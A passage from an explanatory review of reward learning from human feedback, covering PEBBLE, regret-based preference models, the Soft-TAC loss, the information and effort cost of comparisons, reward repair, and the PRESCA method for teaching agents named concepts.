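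At the start of training, both clips in a pair usually show an agent twitching at random, and it is hard to say which is better. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for learning from fewer answers, first lets the agent explore without any user. During this stage, the agent's reward for a state is the logarithm of the distance from that state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states it has already visited. The agent therefore seeks out unfamiliar situations, so the first clips the user sees are more varied.

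PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The learning algorithms in the 2017 experiments relied on fresh experience, partly because rewards recorded earlier go out of date whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues store everything the agent has done and recalculate all the rewards after each update of the model. The agent then needs less new experience, so the user has less training to supervise.

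With 1,400 scripted answers, PEBBLE matched agents trained on the true reward in three tasks with simulated walking and running robots. The researchers' own version of the 2017 method fell short of the corresponding benchmark even with more answers. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks. It chose pairs whose predicted probability was close to 0.5, which helped on the hardest walking task but made no difference on the two easier ones.

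The scripted answers contained no mistakes, so the researchers also taught some behaviours themselves. They needed 200 answers to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg and 50 to teach a backflip, which had taken 900 in 2017. The two teams judged the backflips by eye and didn't test the methods side by side on that task, so the true saving may not be eighteenfold.

Another of their examples involves a tacit preference. A two-legged robot trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward earned top scores while walking on only one leg. After 200 human answers, it used both legs and walked more naturally.

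Muslimani and colleagues cite 14 papers from 2018 to 2025, including PEBBLE, that keep the same basic framework and add ways to reduce the number of answers needed or to train the agent better. Some methods ask for more than a choice between two clips, such as a demonstration or a ranking. Others use semi-supervised learning, which also draws on clips that nobody has judged. All of them must assume something about how a person's answer relates to the reward, and researchers disagree about which assumption is right.

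### What an answer reveals

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. In one of its examples, one clip ends just before a speeding car crashes into a brick wall. In the other, the car scrapes the wall but escapes. The first clip has the higher return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

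They propose that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Write V\*(s) for the highest return the agent can expect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is:

regret = V\*(start) − (return of the clip + V\*(end))

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, five steps away, so V\*(start) is −5. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so a model based on return predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer either clip. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. Putting the negated regrets into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.98 that the user prefers the first.

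Knox and colleagues tested the regret and return accounts on 1,812 answers from 50 online workers, who compared clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. The workers had first learned what each event was worth in dollars. Regret assigned their actual answers a typical probability of 57% (an average loss of 0.57), compared with 54% for return (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Even regret left most of the variation in the answers unexplained.

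Assuming regret helped mainly when answers were scarce. With batches of about 18 to 90 answers, the algorithm more often learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving if it assumed regret rather than return. With about 180 answers or more, the learned rewards always led to near-optimal driving under either assumption. However, the researchers had collected some of the answers specifically to help the algorithm when it assumed return. Without those answers, assuming return led to worse results than driving at random.

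If we assume that people judge by return, the reward can also remain ambiguous however many answers they give. Suppose we add 2 points to every step in the earlier example, so that each step earns 1 point instead of costing 1. Two clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the predicted answers don't change. But the agent now does best by never reaching the goal, because it stops earning points when it gets there. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks, which also avoids this problem. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers based on regret, the learned reward always leads to the right optimal behaviour.

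The proof assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, but a user may misunderstand how the agent's world works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, imagine a robot on a grid with a treasure. One clip shows it taking one step to the left edge, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. A user who wrongly believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first clip. If the agent assumes the user knows that the grid doesn't wrap around, it will conclude that the left edge itself is valuable.

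Their alternative scores a clip by its return plus V(end), where V is the user's estimate, right or wrong, of the return that will follow. The learning algorithm fits the reward and V together, so any mistaken belief goes into V and the reward still describes the user's goal. They prove that this works if the user has a consistent goal and uses the same beliefs about the world to imagine how every clip continues.

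Marklund and Van Roy tested the idea only on two simulated users of a five-by-five grid, who had the same goal but different beliefs about whether the robot could pass through walls. The algorithm recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices between very short clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. As evidence that people look ahead, Marklund and Van Roy cite a 2017 suggestion by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards give credit for behaviour that usually precedes a reward. But Christiano and colleagues were explaining a result in which a script gave the answers, and the script counted only the reward inside each clip. The human answers for Enduro are better evidence, because people gave credit for overtaking that hadn't happened yet.

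The right account may depend on what users are asked to do. The 2017 contractors were instructed to judge only events they witnessed in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there, which steers people towards judging by return. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and interface design can influence how people answer.

A designer can also avoid much of the problem by choosing pairs that start in the same state and end in the same state. The estimates of what happens after each clip cancel out, and in a predictable world all three accounts give the same answer. In the ladder task, one clip could show the agent going through the storage area and the other could show it going round to the same cell, carrying the same things. Marklund and Van Roy found that a shared end state also speeds up learning. Getting such pairs requires either a simulator that can set them up or a lot of recorded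 behaviour to search.

### Soft-TAC and noisy answers

Cross-entropy isn't the only loss that can fit a reward to comparisons. Muslimani and colleagues wanted to train a reward model to maximize TAC, their score for agreement between a reward and a person's choices. TAC jumps when a pair changes order and otherwise stays constant, so it gives a learning algorithm no indication of which way to adjust the weights. Soft-TAC, which they introduced in 2026, replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

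Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G_A − G_B))

loss = 1 − Soft-TAC

G_A and G_B are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the user prefers A and −1 if the user prefers B. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and α controls how steep the curve is. With α = 1 and returns of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the loss is 0.24 if the user picks A and 1.76 if the user picks B.

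The two losses differ most when an answer strongly contradicts the model. If the model gives A a return of 6.0 and B a return of 1.0, and the user picks B, the cross-entropy loss is about 5.0 and the answer pushes the model almost as hard as any answer can. The Soft-TAC loss is just under 2 and the push is close to zero, so such answers have little effect on the model. This helps if the user made a mistake or was reacting to something the model can't represent, but it could hurt if the user was right and the model needs a large correction.

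Muslimani and colleagues also prove that Soft-TAC tolerates noise, meaning that training on answers with some errors leads to the same best reward as training on error-free ones. To see why, write L for the loss on the correct answer to a pair. The losses on the two possible answers always add up to 2, so the loss on the wrong answer is 2 − L. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability η, the expected loss is:

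(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

With a very steep curve, L is 0 if the model's order matches the label and 2 if it doesn't. If 30% of labels are wrong, the expected loss is 0.6 for the correct order and 1.4 for the wrong one. The two are equal at an error rate of 50%, and above that the wrong order has the lower expected loss.

The error rate must therefore be below one half for every pair, not just on average. A user who consistently misreads one kind of clip breaks this condition. The model must also be able to represent a reward that orders every pair as an error-free user would. Otherwise it will get some pairs wrong, and uneven error rates can change which ones. The proof also lets α grow without limit, but an infinitely steep curve is again a jump, which an algorithm can't learn from. In practice, α is therefore finite and the guarantee is only approximate.

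Cross-entropy has no such guarantee, though it may still work with noisy answers. The version in the comparison leaves out the 2017 allowance for random answers, which would also have limited the influence of badly contradicted answers. The table gives average results for the two losses and for each task's original reward.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
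| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher, return (higher is better) | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return (higher is better) | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

The two losses showed no statistically significant difference in any of the first three tasks. Lunar Lander used the 148 human answers from the earlier user study, while Reacher and Hopper used thousands of pairs per person, which the researchers derived from numerical ratings. On Reacher and Hopper, agents trained with either loss performed far worse than agents trained on the original reward, so changing the loss did little to close that gap.

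Soft-TAC's clear gain over cross-entropy came in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5 because the answers that the model couldn't fit cancelled out the others. Those answers had little effect on Soft-TAC, which produced a weight of 7.0 and faster driving. The 1,429 answers came from comparing lap times, so this result doesn't show how Soft-TAC handles human error.

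## What comparisons cost the user

The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over each comparison. But the user has to make many comparisons, partly because each answer conveys so little information, and the time adds up.

### How much one answer can convey

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A user's choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and less if one clip was the more likely choice. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses this limit to argue that robots should choose their questions carefully.

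Suppose a user wants one of 100 walking styles, which combine ten levels of speed with ten levels of softness of step. Six perfect answers can distinguish only 2⁶ = 64 styles, so the user has to give at least seven. Well-chosen questions come close to this minimum. If the user likes a speed less the further it is from their ideal, comparing level 5 with level 6 shows which half of the scale the ideal is in. Finding the ideal speed this way takes at most four questions, and finding the ideal softness takes at most four more, for a total of eight.

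Badly chosen questions waste answers. If a program is already 90% sure which clip the user will pick, the answer adds 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% it adds 0.08. Mistakes also reduce what an answer conveys. If a share η of answers are wrong, each carries at most

1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η) bits.

Finding one style in 100 takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so dividing 6.64 by this figure gives a rough minimum number of answers:

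| Wrong answers | Bits per answer, at most | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 7 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 13 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 24 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 56 |

Even the count in the last row is far below the 700 answers per robot task in 2017. A reward model has to give a number to every state the agent might reach, which is a much larger search than picking from a list of 100.

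Other kinds of feedback can carry more information than a comparison. A rating from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits, and a ranking of four clips up to 4.6. In a game with four controls, a 100-step demonstration is one of 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it carries up to 200 bits, though most of that information describes details the user doesn't care about.

Comparisons can still settle some questions that demonstrations leave open. If the observer of the ladder task demonstrates the plank route, this shows that they prefer it to the storage route and to standing still, but not which of those two they prefer. They can answer that by comparing the two directly. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a full set of comparisons leaves fewer possible rewards than a full set of demonstrations or corrections. The proof concerns the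 uncertainty that remains after all the feedback is in, so each answer can still have low value.

### Feedback on the whole task

Soni and colleagues argue that comparisons would take much more feedback than teaching PRESCA the concept, because each answer has to cover the task as well as the preference. A simulated user taught PRESCA the concept with between 303 and 382 yes-or-no labels. Each label, like each comparison, carries at most one bit, so any reduction in feedback has to come from asking a narrower question.

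However, PRESCA starts with a reward for the task and only adds a penalty. A comparison method can start from the same place:

R(s, a, s′) = R_task(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here g is a correction that an algorithm learns from comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) applies this split to robots and includes the original reward among the inputs to the network that computes g.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same split to fix hand-written rewards that lead to bad behaviour. Each round of its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), trains an agent on the current reward and pairs the agent's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which can be any existing policy, even a poor one. The user picks the better trajectory in each pair, and the algorithm refits g.

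In the ladder task, the reference policy might take the 30-step plank route while the agent takes the 20-step storage route. Before any correction, their returns are 0.865 and 2.91, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of only 0.11 that the observer prefers the plank route. When the observer does prefer it, PBRR could raise the rewards along the plank route or lower those along the storage route. It adds a term to the loss that discourages changes to the preferred trajectory, so most of the correction lowers the rewards along the storage route. A second term keeps g near zero on pairs that the original reward already ranks correctly, such as a delivery and a failed delivery, so the observer doesn't have to teach the task again. PBRR reduces the weight of both terms over the rounds, in case the original reward is wrong in other ways.

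Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and in a grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. For a given number of answers, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. The *Residual Reward Models* approach, which uses the same split but with the ordinary loss, and asks about the pairs for which its models' predictions are most uncertain, did worse overall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a reference policy to guide exploration.

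Each result averages only three training runs, and a program gave all the answers by comparing whole trajectories. A trajectory in the insulin simulation lasts 5,760 steps, and a person would need far longer than a few seconds to judge one. Still, Soni and colleagues' objection is much weaker if a usable task reward exists, as it did in their own experiment. The observer still has to judge each trajectory as a whole, so they can't answer "the delivery was fine, but I object to the route".

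*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tries to narrow the question by telling the user which feature the robot is unsure about. One participant said this cue made it "definitely easier to teach the robot". Another was unsure how much weight to give that feature against the others, and a third preferred to balance the features without help. The cue also requires named features, which users don't have when they can't read the representation.

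### Time and effort in studies with people

Most studies of preference learning count the answers people give, and only a few measure how people experience answering. Those few studies often use the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that covers six aspects of workload, including mental demand, effort and frustration.

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared four kinds of feedback using answers from 144 online workers, half of whom taught an agent to play Lunar Lander. These participants flew the craft themselves, gave a video a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best part of a video with a slider, doing each task five times. Meanwhile, they had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, because slow reactions to a second task can indicate mental load.

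Comparisons took participants longer than demonstrations or thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings, and left them less confident in their answers. Participants also found comparisons harder than thumbs ratings. Marking part of a video was the slowest and hardest method. Yet when participants ranked the four methods, they put demonstrations first and comparisons second, ahead of thumbs ratings. The other half of the participants, who captioned images, ranked thumbs ratings first and comparisons second.

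Some of the extra time is unavoidable because the user has to watch two videos for each comparison. The study didn't train any agents on the answers, so it doesn't show whether the slower answers were more useful for training. Demonstrations did well in a game with four keys, which is weak evidence that they would work for a humanoid with 21 joints.

*Asking Smarter Questions* found the opposite order for a physical robot. Its 12 participants reported a lower overall workload when answering comparisons than 12 people in an earlier study who corrected a robot by moving it by hand. Other differences between the studies may have contributed. But moving a robot arm by hand is more tiring than pressing a few keys, and which kind of feedback takes less effort probably depends on how hard the task is to demonstrate.

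People can tolerate a short series of comparisons well. In *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), participants compared vibration patterns to find one they liked. Their 40 comparisons took 12 minutes and 43 seconds on average, or about 19 seconds each including replays, and they rated the workload at 3.7 out of 20. But a vibration pattern is much simpler than an agent's behaviour, and even at that pace, 700 comparisons would take almost four hours.

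*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, comes closest to testing whether comparisons are cumbersome for preferences that users can name. Participants who chose settings for seven parts of the task on a questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. Describing what they wanted in speech or text took 6 minutes and 16 seconds, and the descriptions ranged from 4 to 226 words. The comparison method asked about every pair of settings, 153 in total. Even at the contractors' pace of three to five seconds per comparison, this would take about 8 to 13 minutes.

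Participants rated the workload of comparisons higher than that of free description on every scale. This supports Soni and colleagues, but a program that chose which pairs to ask about would have needed fewer than 153, and people could also name the settings on the questionnaire.

Users can also judge more than two behaviours at a time. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes an interface for comparing groups of behaviours. If a user prefers everything in one group of five to everything in another, one answer covers 25 pairs. For the same user time, simulated skeletons trained this way performed up to 60% better than those trained with side-by-side comparisons, though only a few people took part.

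*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users, so it measured how well agents learned from feedback, not how much effort people spent giving it. A program generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description in ten environments. The descriptions generally led to the best agents, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In some environments, agents trained on any of the six types of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

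A description in this experiment is a score for a whole cluster of similar states and actions. The program can compute one from the true reward, but a person would first have to understand what the states in the cluster have in common, which an opaque representation prevents. The program also skipped comparisons between clips with nearly equal returns. It produced 10,000 items of each kind, so a person who took four seconds over each comparison would need about 11 hours. The results therefore show how much a reward model can learn from each type of feedback, but not which type would be the least work for a user.

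### Pairs that look alike

People make more mistakes when two clips show nearly equally good behaviour. *S-EPOA* (2024) reports an experiment in which people watched pairs of clips and picked the one that better achieved a stated goal, such as running as fast as possible. Their answers matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank.

Participants in *DAPPER* (2025) judged which of two behaviours was closer to a target, so each pair had a correct answer. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but could tell all the pairs apart once the difference was large enough. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity.

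If a user can't tell the two behaviours apart in 60% of pairs, they have to look at an average of 2.5 pairs for every usable answer. If they also get 20% of the usable answers wrong, finding one walking style among 100 takes at least 24 usable answers, or about 60 pairs.

Asking about the pairs on which several reward models disagree, as in the 2017 experiments, can make this worse. The expected information from an answer is the uncertainty in the models' average prediction, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right. If three equally likely models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the user prefers clip A, the average is 0.5, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the right model would leave 0.65 bits on average, so the expected gain is 0.35 bits. If all three give 0.5, the gain is zero, because every model predicts a random answer.

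*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* recommends this measure partly because it favours questions that are easy to answer. A question scores highly only if each model predicts a confident answer and the predictions differ. But the models may predict a confident answer when the user is unsure. For example, two models can make strongly opposed predictions about behaviours that differ by only a few pixels, which nobody would notice.

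In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), real users often saw no difference between the clips on which the models disagreed most. The researchers let users skip difficult pairs and chose more of the pairs at random. Tests with scripted users don't reveal this problem because scripted users can detect any difference in return, however small.

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose showing the user two pairs of clips. The user says which pair is easier to tell apart, then gives a preference for that pair only. The first answer indicates which pair has the larger difference in value, whereas an ordinary comparison shows only which clip is better, not by how much. Feng and colleagues expect these questions to reduce mental load, but the user has to watch four clips instead of two, so the effect on mental load needs to be measured with people.

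Easy questions can't always identify a preference exactly. Suppose the observer of the ladder task would accept a detour of up to 12 steps to keep the agent out of the storage area. They can easily say that a 2-step detour is worth it and a 40-step detour isn't, but this only places the limit between 2 and 40. To find it exactly, a program has to ask about detours of 12 and 13 steps, where the observer hardly cares. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) describes this as a trade-off, because answers near the point of indifference are the hardest to give, but only they identify the preference exactly. An observer who wants the agent to stay out however long the detour has no such point, so easy questions are enough for that preference.

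### What the clip leaves out

A careful user can also give a wrong answer because the clip doesn't show what they need to see. Suppose the observer of the ladder task watches through a camera that doesn't cover the storage area, while the reward model receives the whole map. In clip A, the agent cuts through the storage area, out of view, and comes back with planks after six steps. In clip B, it goes around the storage area and takes ten steps. The observer sees two successful trips and prefers the quicker one, which teaches the reward model that cutting through the storage area is good.

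The observer's answer depends on what they believe happened off camera. Let q_A and q_B be the probabilities they give to a visit to the storage area in each clip, p the cost of a visit to them, and c the cost of a step. They prefer clip A if

4c > (q_A − q_B) × p

With a step cost of 0.0045 and a visit cost of 2, the left side is 0.018. An observer who thought a visit was one percentage point more likely in clip A would therefore prefer clip B. But an observer who doesn't know about the blind spot has no reason to suspect a visit in either clip, and will always pick A.

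This does more harm than random mistakes, which tend to cancel out over many answers. Here, each new answer gives the wrong reward more weight in the model. The agent then trains on that reward and goes through the storage area more often, so the user sees more fast trips and approves of them. Choosing better pairs doesn't help if the user sees all of them through the same camera. A "can't tell" button helps only if the user realizes that something is missing.

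Designers can reduce the problem by showing users more. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a study in which people rated 200-step clips, because the researchers had found 50-step clips too short to judge the behaviour. They avoided much longer clips because these tend to make reward learning harder. Longer clips also take longer to watch, and they still don't show anything outside the picture. To show that, the designer needs a second camera or a display of the hidden quantity, and has to know what the user might care about. In the ladder task, a designer who knew that the storage area mattered might do better to write a penalty for entering it.

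### More consistent answers

Designers can tell people what to look for, show them examples of good answers and let them practise. Koppol and colleagues did this before each type of feedback. Such training can also bring people's answers closer to the learning algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once PBRR's agent stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof requires users to make no mistakes and to judge trajectories by regret, which few people would do without instruction.

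Another approach is to measure how reliable people are and adjust the algorithm to account for it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a 45-minute session in which people worked with five known rewards, shown on screen as a value for each colour of tile. They gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, and the researchers could check both against the displayed values.

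A designer who doesn't know the true reward can estimate how often a user answers wrongly by showing some pairs twice. If the user errs with probability η, independently each time, the two answers will differ with probability 2η(1 − η). At an error rate of 10%, the answers will differ on an average of 18% of repeated pairs. This check detects random errors but misses consistent ones, such as those of the observer with the blind spot.

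Training people is also limited because an instructor has to tell them what counts as better, and nobody can put a tacit preference fully into words. The instructor could end up replacing the user's sense of a natural walk with a rule about knee angles.

### Borrowing answers

A designer can ask the user for fewer answers instead of making each one more reliable. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* pretrains a reward model on other tasks, then adapts it to a new task with a few answers. The researchers tested this method with real people on four simulated tasks. In the two robot-arm tasks, users found the method's questions easier to answer than those of PEBBLE, the 2021 method that reuses old experience.

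Pretraining shifts much of the work to whoever supplied rewards or answers for the earlier tasks. This is worthwhile if many users want related things, such as a robot arm that reaches for different objects. It helps less if a user's preference has little to do with the earlier tasks. Each mistaken answer also has a larger effect when the user gives only a few.

A developer can also have an AI model compare behaviours. The developer gives a language model, or one that also accepts images, a sentence such as "the agent should deliver the ladder without entering the storage area". The model compares two clips, or descriptions of them, and picks one. It can make thousands of these comparisons while the user does something else. Unlike the scripted users in most experiments, it doesn't need the true reward.

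But an AI labeller does need a sentence describing the preference. It therefore suits preferences the user can name, which comparisons were always a roundabout way to convey, and it removes most of the tedium that Soni and colleagues complained about. It helps much less with tacit preferences. If the user asks for a "natural" walk, the labeller will apply whatever it has learned about natural walks, which may differ from what this user would recognize as one.

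The user also has to check whether the labeller understood. Suppose they spend a few minutes checking 50 of its answers and disagree with five. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The pattern of errors also matters. If all five involve the storage area, the labeller may be unable to tell when the agent is inside it, in which case thousands more of its answers would repeat the same mistake.

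## Teaching the agent a named concept

The observer of the ladder task needs a detector for the storage area. Soni and colleagues' system, PRESCA, trains one from the user's answers to yes-or-no questions about single images.

PRESCA keeps a shared vocabulary of concepts, each with a grounding that works on the agent's images. If "in the storage area" is already in the vocabulary, the user picks it and PRESCA adds a penalty to the reward; otherwise, PRESCA has to learn the concept.

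### Finding examples of a rare concept

The simplest way to teach the agent a concept would be to ask the user to label random states, but this takes many questions because most concepts that people care about are false most of the time. If the agent is in the storage area in 2% of states, a user would have to answer about 5,000 questions to provide 100 positive examples.

PRESCA needs far fewer because the user also explains how the new concept is causally linked to one it already knows. Suppose the vocabulary contains "has the broken ladder". The agent can pick up the broken ladder only in the storage area, so being there is a cause of having it. PRESCA then proceeds as follows:

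1. The user names the new concept and gives its link to the known one.
2. The agent acts at random until the known concept changes from false to true. The state just before the change is probably an example of the new concept, because an agent that has just picked up the broken ladder was standing in the storage area a moment earlier. PRESCA collects 40 of these states, called seeds.
3. The agent takes short random walks from the seeds, and the user says whether each state along the way is in the storage area. This continues until there are 100 positive examples.
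4. PRESCA draws random states from a long run of random behaviour and asks about those until it has 200 negative examples.
5. A small neural network learns from the labelled images to classify new ones.
6. PRESCA adds a penalty to the reward for every state in which the classifier detects the concept.

The random walks rely on what Soni and colleagues call concept locality, the assumption that a concept true in one state is usually true in nearby states. For example, an agent in the storage area can turn around or take a step and still be inside. Locality would fail for a momentary event, such as a robot's hand knocking against a glass, because the concept would be false in nearly all of the next few states.

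Drawing negative examples at random relies on the concept being false in most states, an assumption called concept rarity. A household robot is indoors nearly all the time, so random states would supply few negative examples of "indoors". A designer could avoid this problem by teaching the opposite concept, "outdoors".

PRESCA can accept the seeds without the user's confirmation if the known concept has an exact grounding and only one possible cause. In the ladder example, the agent can also build a working ladder from planks, so it may not be holding the broken ladder just before it gets a working one. The user therefore has to confirm the seeds.

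Soni and colleagues also sketch how to reward the agent for visiting a place. A bonus for every state there would encourage the agent to stay or keep coming back. They suggest adding a marker to the state and giving the bonus only when the marker switches on. It switches on at the first visit and stays on.

### Several concepts in a row

The vocabulary may not contain anything that follows directly from the new concept. If it has only "ladder at the target", for example, the user has to give a longer chain, in which being in the storage area leads to having the broken ladder, then to having a working ladder, and then to a ladder at the target. PRESCA works backwards from the known concept, learning each concept in turn and using it to find seeds for the one before.

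Fully labelling every concept in the chain would take a lot of work. The intermediate concepts never enter the reward, so their classifiers only have to be good enough to find seeds. PRESCA therefore starts by training a classifier for each of them with less labelling, using marked image patches to help.

The user looks at 15 seed images of the intermediate concept and draws the smallest box around the part of each image that shows it. For "has the broken ladder", this would be the cell where the agent is carrying the broken ladder. PRESCA then searches a large set of unlabelled images for similar patches. To measure similarity, it trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patch into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the patch from them. Two patches count as similar if their lists are similar. An 8-by-8-pixel box fits into a 56-by-56 image in 49 × 49 = 2,401 positions,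 and the image's score is the best match among them.

For each box, PRESCA treats the 5% of images with the highest scores as positive examples. It then averages each image's scores over all the boxes and treats the 75% with the lowest averages as negative. Many of these labels may be wrong. If only 2% of the images show the concept, at least three in five of the positive examples for each box are wrong.

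PRESCA therefore keeps track of how well the cheap classifier works. It maintains an estimated success rate ε, which starts at 1. With probability ε, it uses the cheap classifier to propose a seed for the next concept and asks the user whether the proposal is right. Otherwise, it collects ordinary labels for an accurate classifier of the intermediate concept. After each proposal, it updates the estimate:

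ε_new = 0.9 × ε_old + 0.1 × (share of all proposals so far that were right)

If the first two proposals are wrong, ε falls to 0.9 and then to 0.81. After ten wrong proposals in a row it is about 0.35, and PRESCA uses most of its questions to collect labels for the accurate classifier. If the proposals keep succeeding, ε stays near 1 and the user never has to label the intermediate concept in full. The process stops when PRESCA has enough seeds, or when it has enough labels to train the accurate classifier and use it to find the seeds.

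### Results on the ten maps

Agents trained with PRESCA delivered the ladder and stayed out of the storage area on all ten maps, whichever concept was known at the start. An agent trained on the original reward delivered the ladder every time but always entered the storage area, as Soni and colleagues had intended when they set the bonus for the broken ladder. The amount of feedback depended on the length of the chain:

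| Concept known at the start | Chain length | Labels | Boxes | Labels if PRESCA uses no boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the broken ladder | 1 | 303 | 0 | – |
| Has a working ladder | 2 | 381 | 15 | 527 |
| Ladder at the target | 3 | 382 | 30 | 689 |

The researchers required 100 positive and 200 negative examples, so the classifier would have needed 300 of the 303 labels even if every question had been useful. The other three were presumably surplus answers, such as random states that turned out to be inside the storage area when PRESCA was sampling for negatives. The experiment doesn't show whether 150 labels would have been enough.

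With a chain of two, the user gave 78 more labels. At least 40 of these confirmed seeds for the storage area, which needed checking because PRESCA found them with a learned classifier that could be wrong. The 20 seeds for "has the broken ladder" probably needed confirming too, because a working ladder has two possible causes. Extending the chain to three added only one label, which makes sense if the agent must have a ladder to get one to the target, because PRESCA could then accept the additional seeds without asking.

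The boxes saved 146 labels in the chain of two and 307 in the chain of three, or about ten labels per box. Drawing a box takes longer than answering yes or no. If it took a user more than about ten times as long, the boxes would take more time than they saved. Soni and colleagues counted labels and boxes but didn't measure the time for either.

### What the experiment leaves open

The user in these experiments was a program that never made a mistake. This is fairly realistic for the ladder task, since anyone can see whether a drawn robot is standing on the green floor. It would be less realistic for "near the stove", because two people might disagree about what counts as near, and one person might judge it differently on different days.

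The small world also makes the seeds easy to find. For a chain of three, an agent acting at random has to get a ladder and deliver it many times before PRESCA can begin. This is feasible on a 49-cell grid with seven actions. A real robot that moved its joints at random would probably never assemble anything, so a designer would need recorded behaviour or a partly trained agent. The test maps were also the same ten that supplied the training images, so the results don't show whether the classifier would recognise the storage area on a new map.

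Soni and colleagues compared PRESCA with an agent that ignored the preference and with a version of PRESCA without the boxes. They left out learning from comparisons, so they did not measure any saving in user effort over that method. A fair test would give both methods the same task reward and the same amount of a real person's time. That time would have to include explaining the causal link, which PRESCA received in the setup.

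The saving for later users, who can pick a learned concept from the vocabulary, is also an assumption. The experiment involved one simulated user and one target concept, so it did not test reuse. Reuse also depends on later users meaning the same thing by the same words.

Even so, PRESCA has an advantage that doesn't depend on the number of labels. The storage-area classifier is a neural network that the user can't read, just as they couldn't read a reward model. But it detects a single named concept, so the user can test it on its own, switch its penalty off, or replace it without changing the rest of the reward.

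### Choosing which states to label

Later work has reduced the labelling needed in more ambitious settings. *LICORICE* (2024) describes a method for agents whose networks have two parts, one that predicts concepts from the image and one that chooses actions using only those concepts. Because all its actions depend on concepts, such an agent needs many more of them than the ladder agent's reward does. In the grid world DoorKey, for example, it uses 12, including whether the door is open.

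As in preference learning, the method alternates between collecting answers and training the agent. It skips many states in each trajectory because consecutive images are almost identical. It then selects the remaining states on which several concept classifiers disagree. With five classifiers, a state gets a disagreement score of 0.4 if three classify it as "open" and two as "closed", and 0 if all five agree.

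With 300 labels, the agent reached 99% of the maximum reward in DoorKey. The video games Boxing and Pong took 3,000 and 5,000 labels, because their concepts include positions with hundreds of possible values. An earlier method that labelled everything used 1 million to 15 million labels per environment and did about equally well. Skipping similar states mattered most in DoorKey, where the agent reached only 78% of the maximum without it. In DynamicObstacles, another grid world, the reward fell to 58% without selection by disagreement.

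The labels in these tests came from the games' own code or memory, so again no person was involved. The researchers also tried using labels from GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a neural network trained on pictures and text that can answer questions about an image). GPT-4o mislabelled 30% of the concepts in DoorKey and 13% in DynamicObstacles, and the resulting agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward. In the other three environments, the agents reached less than 25%.

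The classifiers trained on GPT-4o's labels were about as inaccurate as GPT-4o in most environments. In some environments, training them on more of its labels didn't reliably help.

### Asking a vision-language model

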